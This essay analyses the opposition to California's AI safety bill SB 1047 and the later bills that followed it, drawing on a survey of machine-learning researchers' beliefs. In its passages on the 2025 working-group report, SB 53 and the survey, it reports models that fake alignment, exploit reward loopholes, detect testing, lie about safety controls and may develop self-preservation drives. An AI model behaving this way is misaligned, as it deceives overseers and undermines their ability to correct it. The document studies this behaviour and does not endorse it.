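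In June, the legislature limited the shutdown duty to derivatives that the developer controlled, including unmodified copies, but the text still applied a shutdown to "a covered model" without that condition. The text was still ambiguous when Li wrote her article on 6 August. Marcus and Bengio (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, replied that the duty did not apply to copies outside the developer's control. Brookings was less sure that Li had misrepresented the bill. Amendments later that month limited the duty to models "controlled by a developer", so the objection fails against the final text.

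The objection about liability still applied after the amendments. A developer might decide that publishing a model's weights was too great a legal risk, which would hurt people who could never afford to train such a model themselves. Marcus's reply that a company spending $100 million is not "little tech" does not address this indirect effect. Zoe Lofgren described it more clearly in a letter to Wiener from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), writing that small companies have advanced models because bigger companies made them available.

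Academic researchers would be affected in the same way. Li admitted that academic models fell below the thresholds in 2024, but she hoped for public investment that would let universities train larger ones. The final text defined a developer as a nongovernmental person or organisation, so a private university such as Stanford would have been covered, though a public one might have been exempt. Researchers also need to study other people's models. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, wrote in his comment on the veto letter that open-source models were essential for AI safety research. Many of the academics who signed the letter supporting the bill also worked with open models every day, but they thought some future models might be too dangerous to release.

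If the objection is only that products and research would be lost, it gets weaker as the risk rises. But its supporters often make the bolder claim that open models make everyone safer. Ion Stoica said the bill would produce "a more dangerous, less safe world", according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. The AI Alliance argued that open software had historically been more secure because many people could look for its flaws. Howard added that if a few large companies control AI, a failure at one of them can do more damage.

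This claim depends on an unstated estimate that either misuse will be limited or open models will help defenders more than attackers. Suppose the open models that the bill would keep off the market are worth $2 billion in products and research. If the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe is 0.01 percent and these models raise or lower it by a tenth, the difference in expected damage is $10 million, so releasing them is worthwhile even if they raise the risk. If the chance is 5 percent, the difference is $5 billion, and open release is a very good idea if the models lower the risk but a bad one if they raise it.

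Lofgren at least stated her estimate openly. She wrote that the dangers of releasing some models might justify the precaution, "but current evidence suggests otherwise". She cited a July 2024 federal report that advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them yet. Better evidence of danger could therefore have answered her objection.

The comparison with open software partly supports the AI Alliance's position. When someone finds a flaw in an open program, its developers can publish a repair and honest users can install it. Researchers can find flaws in open models too, and Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself in July 2026. But a person who wants to misuse a model will keep the old version. Bengio gave the example of an open model that nobody could recall, even though people were using it to generate child pornography on a massive scale, against its developer's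 terms of use.

Whether open models make the world safer probably depends on the kind of harm. Defenders against cyberattacks can find and repair flaws with the same model that attackers use. A model that helps someone make a pathogen may help much less with detecting it and developing a vaccine, since that takes physical work and time. For loss of control, more researchers can look for dangerous tendencies in open models, but nobody can shut down every copy of a model that has them.

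The same dispute returned in 2026 after Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, nearly matched the best American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a passage Willison quotes, the companies argued that open weights let a broad community find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei did not sign the letter. He said he had "never advocated" a ban, but he has argued that developers can't withdraw access to released weights or update their guardrails.

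Kimi K3 also strengthens an objection that does not depend on how dangerous AI is. If a Chinese company publishes a model as capable as one that a California law keeps private, the law averts little harm. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026), warns that restricting access will not stop sophisticated actors from getting advanced capabilities. This objection was weaker in 2024 because American companies had a larger lead.

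### Thresholds based on computing and cost

Li called the bill's threshold arbitrary. Newsom warned in his veto message that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because small, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A driver at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 70, but a speed limit needs a number. SB 1047's thresholds determined which developers had to test their models, not which models were dangerous. Russell and colleagues wrote that no model had yet exceeded the computing threshold, so the bill would initially have applied only to models more powerful than any people had experience with.

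Legislators added the cost threshold partly because of worries about small firms. According to Brookings, the bill originally used computing power alone, which would eventually have brought smaller companies under the law as computing got cheaper. The cost threshold also left out cheap models that might be dangerous, which was Newsom's concern. A legislature can't fully satisfy both people who want small developers left alone and people who think small models may be as dangerous as large ones.

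If small models are dangerous, Newsom's objection is a reason to extend the law rather than reject it, perhaps by requiring tests of any model trained on data about dangerous pathogens. His warning about a false sense of security is a better argument against the bill itself, because a law that made people careless about small models could do harm. But he gave no evidence that the bill would have this effect, and the state could have kept warning people about small models after passing a law on large ones.

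Unlike the other objections, the complaint that some large models are harmless is about the cost of unnecessary tests, which a 5 percent risk of catastrophe would usually outweigh.

### Applications and immature science

Ng, Howard and the AI Alliance wanted the government to regulate how people use AI, not how companies develop it. This works well when an identifiable company sells a product for a known purpose, as with medical devices and hiring software, but badly for catastrophes. If a criminal uses a general model to build a weapon, Russell and colleagues asked, "what is the 'application'?" Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, added that nobody could enforce limits on use against the users, let alone against the systems themselves. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, before anyone had put the model responsible into a product. Rules on applications can still help, for example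 by requiring companies that sell DNA to check their customers, but granting the risk weakens the claim that such rules are enough.

Lofgren's strongest objection was that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the bill relied on standards nobody had written yet. This objection hardly fits a belief that alignment is easy, since the standards would then be much less of a problem. It applies at any level of risk to a law that prescribes exact tests, because greater danger doesn't make the wrong tests useful. But SB 1047 left most of the content of a safety protocol to the developer, and companies had already promised at a summit in Seoul to carry out similar evaluations. By August, Anthropic saw the immature science as a reason both to avoid detailed rules and to push companies to develop the science. A later analysis by the California State Assembly quotes a warning that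 waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. If the risk is granted, the objection therefore becomes an argument for duties to test models and report accidents, because these duties would produce some of the missing knowledge.

### A state acting alone

Li wanted "uniform and well-reasoned rules", and Microsoft, which took no position on the bill, told KQED it would prefer federal legislation. Complying with different laws in fifty states would be expensive for developers, and the federal government has more expertise in weapons and national security. Lofgren also warned that companies might leave California or stop releasing models there. Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research said in a comment on the veto letter that his company had begun moving its offices out of the state. But the bill's definition of a developer did not mention where a company was based, so a company that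 moved might still have been covered.

Federal law took precedence over the bill wherever the two conflicted, and the bill required developers to consider guidance from federal agencies. Bengio agreed with Li that a federal law would be better, but he thought state action was essential because Congress was gridlocked. Anthropic also preferred federal rules in theory, but in August 2024 it doubted that Congress would act in time. It repeated this position when it later endorsed another California bill.

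Suppose the 5 percent risk is spread evenly over ten years, or half a percentage point a year. A state law that takes effect now and cuts the risk by a tenth would avert half a point over the decade. A federal law twice as effective would avert the same amount if it took effect after five years, and less if it took effect later. The state could also pass its law now and let a federal one replace it, though having state laws might make Congress less likely to act.

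Whether states have the right to make such rules is a constitutional question that doesn't depend on the risk, but the practical case for waiting is weaker when the risk is high because each year of delay is more dangerous. In September 2026, two years after the veto and following reports on the Hugging Face attack, lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called on the leading AI companies to agree on a framework for pacing their work, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. This was a request rather than a law, so it did not add to the patchwork of state rules.

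### Rules that entrench large firms

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out almost without human oversight. Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation, and LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into passing rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. In 2023, he had similarly accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying "to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to Futurism.

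LeCun's accusation makes claims about both motives and effects. If companies exaggerate the danger to burden their competitors, that motive is a reason to distrust their estimates, but it no longer matters once someone grants a 5 percent risk on other grounds. A fire alarm company profits when people fear fires, but people should still buy alarms if their houses might burn down. LeCun had an interest too, since he worked for Meta, whose open models such rules might restrict.

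A compliance cost that is the same for every covered developer favours the largest companies. If complying with a law costs each developer $5 million a year, that is 5 percent of a $100 million training budget but only 0.5 percent of a $1 billion budget. SB 1047 reduced this problem by exempting developers below its thresholds, but the smallest developers it covered would still have been at a disadvantage.

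OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk's company xAI supported it, according to Astral Codex Ten. That makes it hard to call the bill a plan by the industry's leaders, though it doesn't rule out regulatory capture, since a law can end up helping large companies that opposed it. In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that companies with closed models stood to benefit from more scrutiny of open ones. Within a week, OpenAI had signed the letter defending open weights.

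Ng warned that lobbyists would target the five-person board of the bill's proposed Frontier Model Division, which could set standards and charge fees. A later draft replaced the division with a nine-member board. It had to include a member of the open-source community, and no member could have a financial interest in the companies the board regulated. Large companies could still have lobbied the officials who appointed the board, but the most serious version of Ng's objection applied only to the earlier draft.

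The objection gets weaker as the risk rises if it is only about prices and competition. But LeCun also thinks that control of AI by a few companies is a greater danger than AI running amok. If AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, the companies that control it may gain enormous power over everyone else. Ng (2026) wrote in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that the US government and Anthropic had both shown they could restrict other people's access to frontier models, and that businesses and countries were looking for AI that nobody could take away from them.

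This fear is most serious if alignment is easy, because a company can use AI to dominate other people only if the AI does what the company wants. If alignment is hard, a monopolist's system might act against its owner, and having many independent developers would make it more likely that one of them builds a system nobody can control. LeCun's optimism about alignment therefore supports his opposition to rules that favour large firms, though not because aligned AI would be harmless.

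## What later bills and surveys of researchers show

SB 1047 never became law, but California and New York both passed narrower AI safety laws in 2025. People's responses to these laws can help show why they opposed SB 1047, without relying on the reasons they gave in 2024. Those who opposed SB 1047 because of how it was written should object less to laws without the disputed provisions, while those who thought the danger was negligible should still object, because they would see even a cheap law as a waste of money.

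Support for a cheap law is weak evidence of a person's view of alignment. In the earlier invented example, suppose a law only makes companies publish plans and report accidents, and so averts 2 percent of the harm instead of 10 percent. Even if alignment is so easy that m is zero, the misuse risk makes the law worth $100 million, so a person who is certain that alignment is easy should support it if it costs $50 million. Continued opposition is more informative, although people may also oppose the law because they think it would achieve nothing or that states should not regulate AI.

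### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Li, Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the working group that Newsom appointed after his veto. The group published its final report in June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state draws on what companies know about their own systems but has others check their claims. This would include published safety information, outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

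One reason for the checks was the history of tobacco, where suppressing independent research left consumers less informed and undermined state efforts to protect them. Bommasani and colleagues said they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives. They also argued that evidence includes predictions and simulations as well as past harm, since people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. This would be a good answer to the complaint that SB 1047 dealt with hypothetical risks if predictions about AI were nearly as reliable as those about bombs. They are not yet, and the working group called the science of testing AI immature.

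The group treated loss of control as a risk with unclear but growing evidence, along with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. It described models that seemed aligned in training but later pursued other objectives, and models that exploited loopholes to earn rewards. Models could also often detect testing, so the tests might underestimate the danger. Bommasani and colleagues called these effects benign for now but thought they might foreshadow harm. Given these concerns, they were probably not confident that alignment is easy.

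Two lead writers and many contributors worked on the text, so it may contain compromises that Li would not have chosen. Joseph Gonzalez, who had supported the veto, was a senior adviser. Ion Stoica and Arvind Narayanan commented on the draft, as did Bengio and Lessig, who had supported SB 1047. People from both sides could clearly work on the same proposals, though commenting on a draft doesn't mean endorsing the result.

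Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that the recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had just vetoed, but that the group did not seriously discuss legal liability. Wiener then wrote SB 53 to put the recommendations into law. The table compares SB 53 with SB 1047, using the summary in *What They Are Saying* from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

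| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | yes, with redactions | yes, with redactions |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Protection for whistleblowers | yes | yes |
| Public computing cluster | yes | yes |
| Specific duty to report dangerous deception by a model | no | yes |
| Liability for harm caused by a model | damages if the developer failed to take reasonable care | no new liability |

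SB 53 requires companies to follow their safety plans as well as write them, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins. An analysis by the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". It still applies only to models trained with a very large amount of computing power, the kind of threshold that Li and Newsom had criticised. The working group had called thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and wanted the state to be able to replace them as AI changes.

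The duty to report deception concerns alignment more directly than most of SB 1047 did. If a developer finds during testing that a model has lied about how well its safety controls work, and the lie materially raises the risk of catastrophe, the developer must tell the state. Someone who thinks advanced AI will do as it is told should expect few such reports, but might still support the duty because it would require little of developers if the problem never arose.

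Removing the disputed provisions reduced opposition. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for requiring disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. Transformer reported that technology companies were still pushing back against the new bill, though more quietly. A company could do that without any view on alignment, since even a light rule is a burden. Stuart Russell backed SB 53 despite its weaker duties, as one would expect from someone who thinks the danger is serious and prefers a small law to none.

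### Li after the veto

Li's main objections in 2024 concerned liability, open models and research. The group she co-led recommended transparency and left liability out, as one would expect if she had objected to the bill's drafting. This doesn't prove that she had, because Newsom had asked the group for guardrails that would reduce risk, and it could hardly have answered that none were needed. The group also declined to take sides on legislation, so its report doesn't show whether she supported SB 53.

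In September 2026, while AI executives were debating whether to slow down, she went further and called for more oversight by independent institutions and public bodies, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. She said companies' own researchers can test a particular model, but their tests are no substitute for common standards set by government, industry and universities. The Chinese financial site East Money dates her remarks to 22 September.

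SB 1047 would have required outside audits, so Li's later position overlaps with part of the bill she opposed. The two views are consistent because the public can learn from an audit whether a company has taken precautions, whereas liability can make the company pay for what somebody else did with its model. She also said that the risks depend on how people develop, manage and use AI, and that people must control the technology. This view concerns who is responsible and doesn't imply that control will be easy.

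### Ng and the fight over state laws

In July 2025, Congress passed a large budget bill without a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium, according to Taylor Jones (2026), in *Statement*, for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules. Ng (2025), in *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation*, regretted that the moratorium was dropped. He wanted regulators to have time to learn which risks were realistic, because he thought lobbyists were most likely to get bad rules passed while a technology was new and poorly understood.

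Ng's letter also criticised New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature had passed in June. He wrote that it placed unreasonable requirements on model builders to guard against "theoretical 'critical harms'", and that it would hamper open source without making anyone meaningfully safer. The first objection is about the size of the risk, but the second is about the law's effectiveness and would matter even if the risk were large.

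His comments on Texas don't distinguish between the two explanations. He wrote that an early version of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act shared many of SB 1047's problems, and that complying with it would have been "safety theater". He was pleased when the legislature cut it back, and the final law focused on particular applications and placed more of the burden on government agencies than on companies. His approval fits the drafting explanation, but someone who thought that frontier models posed no special danger would have welcomed the same changes.

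The moratorium is more revealing, because the expected damage from waiting depends on the risk. In the earlier example of a 5 percent risk spread over ten years, a ten-year moratorium on state laws would cost $5 billion in expected damage, and a two-year one would cost $1 billion. Ng conceded that ten years was perhaps too long and suggested two. Anyone who accepts these damage figures would need to expect large benefits from the delay to support it, whereas someone who shares Ng's risk estimate of one in ten million would expect almost no damage from waiting. His low estimate doesn't make his case depend on alignment being easy, since most of his optimism came from expecting people to contain a rogue system.

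In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws on developers' liability. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), the plan would also shield developers from lawsuits and create no new rule-making agency. Ng wrote that it would clear the way for people to develop AI in beneficial ways. His support suggests that he objects to the duties state laws impose, not only to their inconsistency, because the plan would not replace them with equally strict federal duties. Lawmakers from the states with the strictest laws objected that the plan would stop them from enforcing safety rules, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported.

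Ng was more accommodating later in 2026, when he accepted a White House order on frontier models because he thought the risk from cyberattacks was real. In a letter in The Batch, he called the order "a close call" and compared excessive AI rules to state laws that make people train for hundreds of hours before they may braid hair for money. He wrote that braiding carries a small risk of spreading lice or infection, but that having no regulation would be better than having that much.

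The comparison works only if the harm from AI is also small. Few people would object to requiring hundreds of hours of training for someone whose mistake could black out a city. Ng's position changed when he accepted that a particular risk was real, which suggests that his view of the danger affects his view of the rules. The order was also mostly voluntary for AI companies, so the light burden on them may have mattered just as much.

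### LeCun and the proposals of 2026

LeCun's opposition has not softened much. He accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture in November 2025, and in his 2026 Fortune interview he was still more worried about regulatory capture than about extinction. The test predicts this persistence for someone who thinks the danger is small, as LeCun has often said he does.

But one would also expect it from someone committed to open models. The Korea Times reports that he is chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, an AI Alliance plan to train a large model on data that countries and companies keep on their own computers. He would have a reason to resist rules that endanger such projects, whatever he thought about alignment. His complaint about Anthropic also concerned tougher regulation in general, so it doesn't show what he thinks of a law that only requires companies to publish their plans and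 report accidents.

Reactions to newer proposals, such as the 269-page federal bill GAAIA, could separate the explanations better. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that GAAIA combines transparency rules like those in SB 53 with regular outside audits. Federally licensed auditors would judge both whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether it had followed them. Critics who mainly disliked having fifty sets of state rules should find this bill much easier to accept than SB 1047, while those who think nobody yet knows what precautions are adequate should dislike the audits, because the auditors would not know either.

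In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested several international agreements in an essay on slowing AI development. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, the easiest would ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. A much harder one would set a "speed limit" on AI that develops better versions of itself. The ban is mainly about misuse, while the speed limit would address loss of control and also slow the spread of abilities that people could misuse. By December, Amodei was proposing to write the speed limit into law, Michael Parekh's newsletter (2026) reported.

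The two proposals resemble the pair of bills that would best test the common explanation. But the speed limit would cost far more than the ban, so a person might reject it for that reason alone.

### Employers, investors and companies

Critics on each side say the other side's position serves that side's business interests. LeCun worked for Meta, whose open models SB 1047 might have restricted, and now has his own company, AMI Labs. Ng runs AI Fund, which starts companies that may benefit from cheap access to other people's models. Li founded World Labs, an AI company that might one day grow large enough to fall under rules on frontier developers.

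Supporters of regulation have comparable interests. Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, according to Fortune. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models signed an open letter asking for ways to slow the automated development of AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Safety nonprofits also depend on donors who think the danger is serious.

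Having a stake in an argument doesn't make the argument wrong. Ng's claim that a developer can't foresee every use of a model would be just as true or false if he owned no companies, and the same goes for Amodei's claim that competition makes AI more dangerous. Karpf agreed with Amodei about competition but denied that Amodei should decide how fast the industry moves. It makes sense to separate these questions, because a company's interests matter a great deal when people have to trust it with power or rely on evidence that only it can see, but much less when anyone can check the argument.

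Nor does an interest reveal what a person believes, and it can even make their position less informative. Suppose half of all researchers think alignment is easy. Among researchers with no financial stake, 60 percent of those optimists and 30 percent of the others oppose a bill. Someone from this group who opposes it then has a 67 percent chance of being an optimist. Now consider researchers whose companies would lose money, and suppose that 90 percent of the optimists and 80 percent of the others oppose it. An opponent from this group has only a 53 percent chance of being an optimist, barely more than before anyone knew their position. (All these percentages are invented.)

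The same reasoning applies to support for a bill. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, SB 53 largely wrote into law promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. A company that was already keeping those promises would lose little by supporting the bill, and might gain if its competitors had to keep them too. Anthropic's endorsement is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks AI is.

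LeCun kept opposing strict rules after he left Meta, so his salary there can't fully explain his position. But his move to AMI Labs gave him a new reason to dismiss LLM developers' warnings, which makes it hard to separate his interests from his beliefs.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

Private beliefs are hard to infer from public positions, so it would help to ask a large number of researchers directly. Field's survey, which found the "controllable tool" cluster of beliefs described earlier, is the most detailed attempt to learn why they disagree. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He asked the 111 who took part how familiar they were with various technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 to 5.

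Several of the statements correspond to terms in the earlier formula:

| Statement | Agreed | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | capability (c) |
| Existing methods can produce it | 27% | capability (c) |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | loss of control (m), through alignment |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | loss of control (m), through alignment |
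| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | loss of control (m), through containment |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | cost and usefulness of safety work |

The survey defined advanced AI as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. LeCun's doubts about current methods seem to be common, since only about a quarter of respondents thought those methods could produce such systems. Only a minority expected advanced AI to remain a tool without goals, fewer than expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

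The answers formed two clusters. People in the cluster Field called "uncontrollable agent" expected self-preservation drives to emerge, thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, and tended to know more about AI safety research. People in the "controllable tool" cluster knew less about it and wanted advanced AI sooner. Respondents who wanted advanced AI "soon" gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement about turning AIs off, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8.

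That is the closest the survey comes to linking beliefs about control with views on policy. But none of the nine statements was about regulation, and someone who wants advanced AI soon might still support a safety law, just as many people want both fast progress and strict tests for new medicines. The survey therefore can't measure whether researchers who find alignment easy are more likely to oppose a bill like SB 1047.

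Industry respondents to the survey were the most likely of the three professional groups to call catastrophic risks overstated (average 3.57), but the least likely to agree that safety work wastes time (average 1.86). Doubt about catastrophic risks therefore doesn't necessarily imply opposition to safety work. One respondent objected to restrictions on AI development in a written comment, but on the grounds that enemy nations were already overtaking the United States, which doesn't require any view on alignment.

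These group averages are only suggestive. Field's percentages for each profession are consistent with a total of 86 respondents, including about 57 academics, 14 people in industry and 8 safety researchers. Even for the whole sample, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points in each direction if respondents had been randomly selected. They were not, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

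Field mentions a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, which questioned thousands of NeurIPS authors. Roughly 40 percent of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10 percent. It would therefore be wrong to treat LeCun and Ng as typical machine learning researchers. But this figure combines capability, alignment and everything else that could go wrong, so it doesn't show how hard the respondents thought alignment was.

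A sceptic's estimate of the risk can be low without being zero, and the difference affects how much a safety law is worth. Field writes that LeCun considers the chance of an existential catastrophe effectively zero, but lists the 2023 post cited in support as "< 1%". On Jones's valuation, a law that reduced a 1 percent risk of death by one ten-thousandth of its size would be worth $390 million to Californians, but it would be worth nothing if the risk were zero.

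### Are sceptics unfamiliar with the arguments?

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Only 21 percent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it at all.) Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23).

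That link is weak, but there was a larger gap between people who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways for humans to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and those who didn't. Of those who knew it, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the others. But only about 25 people knew the term, so 15 percent is about four people. If all eight safety researchers were in this group and none agreed, the figure for the other 17 would be about 24 percent, and the gap would shrink from 26 points to 17.

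It is also unclear whether learning about instrumental convergence makes people worry, because people who already worry are more likely to read about it. Field ran an experiment that could have helped to answer this. Participants were randomly assigned to read either an excerpt from Russell or another writer who warns about the dangers of technology, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Reading for less than five minutes is a poor substitute for knowing a subject, so this result neither supports nor refutes Field's suggestion.

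Unfamiliarity with the safety arguments also does not easily explain why the best-known opponents object. LeCun debated instrumental convergence with Russell at length and in public in 2019. He understood the argument and thought designers could deal with it.

### A survey that could answer the question

Measuring the link between how hard researchers think alignment is and whether they oppose a bill would require asking the same researchers about both. The survey would need separate questions about when dangerous systems will arrive, how hard they will be to align, whether people could contain them and how likely misuse is. It would also need to describe a particular bill, because researchers may disagree about "regulation" only because they are imagining different laws.

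Legislatures don't produce pairs of bills that differ only in the risk they address, but researchers could also invent such a pair. Half the participants, chosen at random, would read about a bill against loss of control, and the rest about a bill against misuse with the same duties, penalties and cost. If people who think alignment is easy opposed only the loss-of-control bill, their optimism would probably be the reason. If they opposed both bills equally, the reason would have to be something else, such as the cost, the effect on open models or a general dislike of regulation.

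The survey would need a larger sample than Field's. With 100 answers, a correlation has to be about 0.2 to stand out from chance, and with 400, about 0.1. Because the survey would describe researchers in general, it could not show why a particular person opposed a bill. For Li, Ng and LeCun, the best evidence would still be their arguments and how they respond when the bills change.
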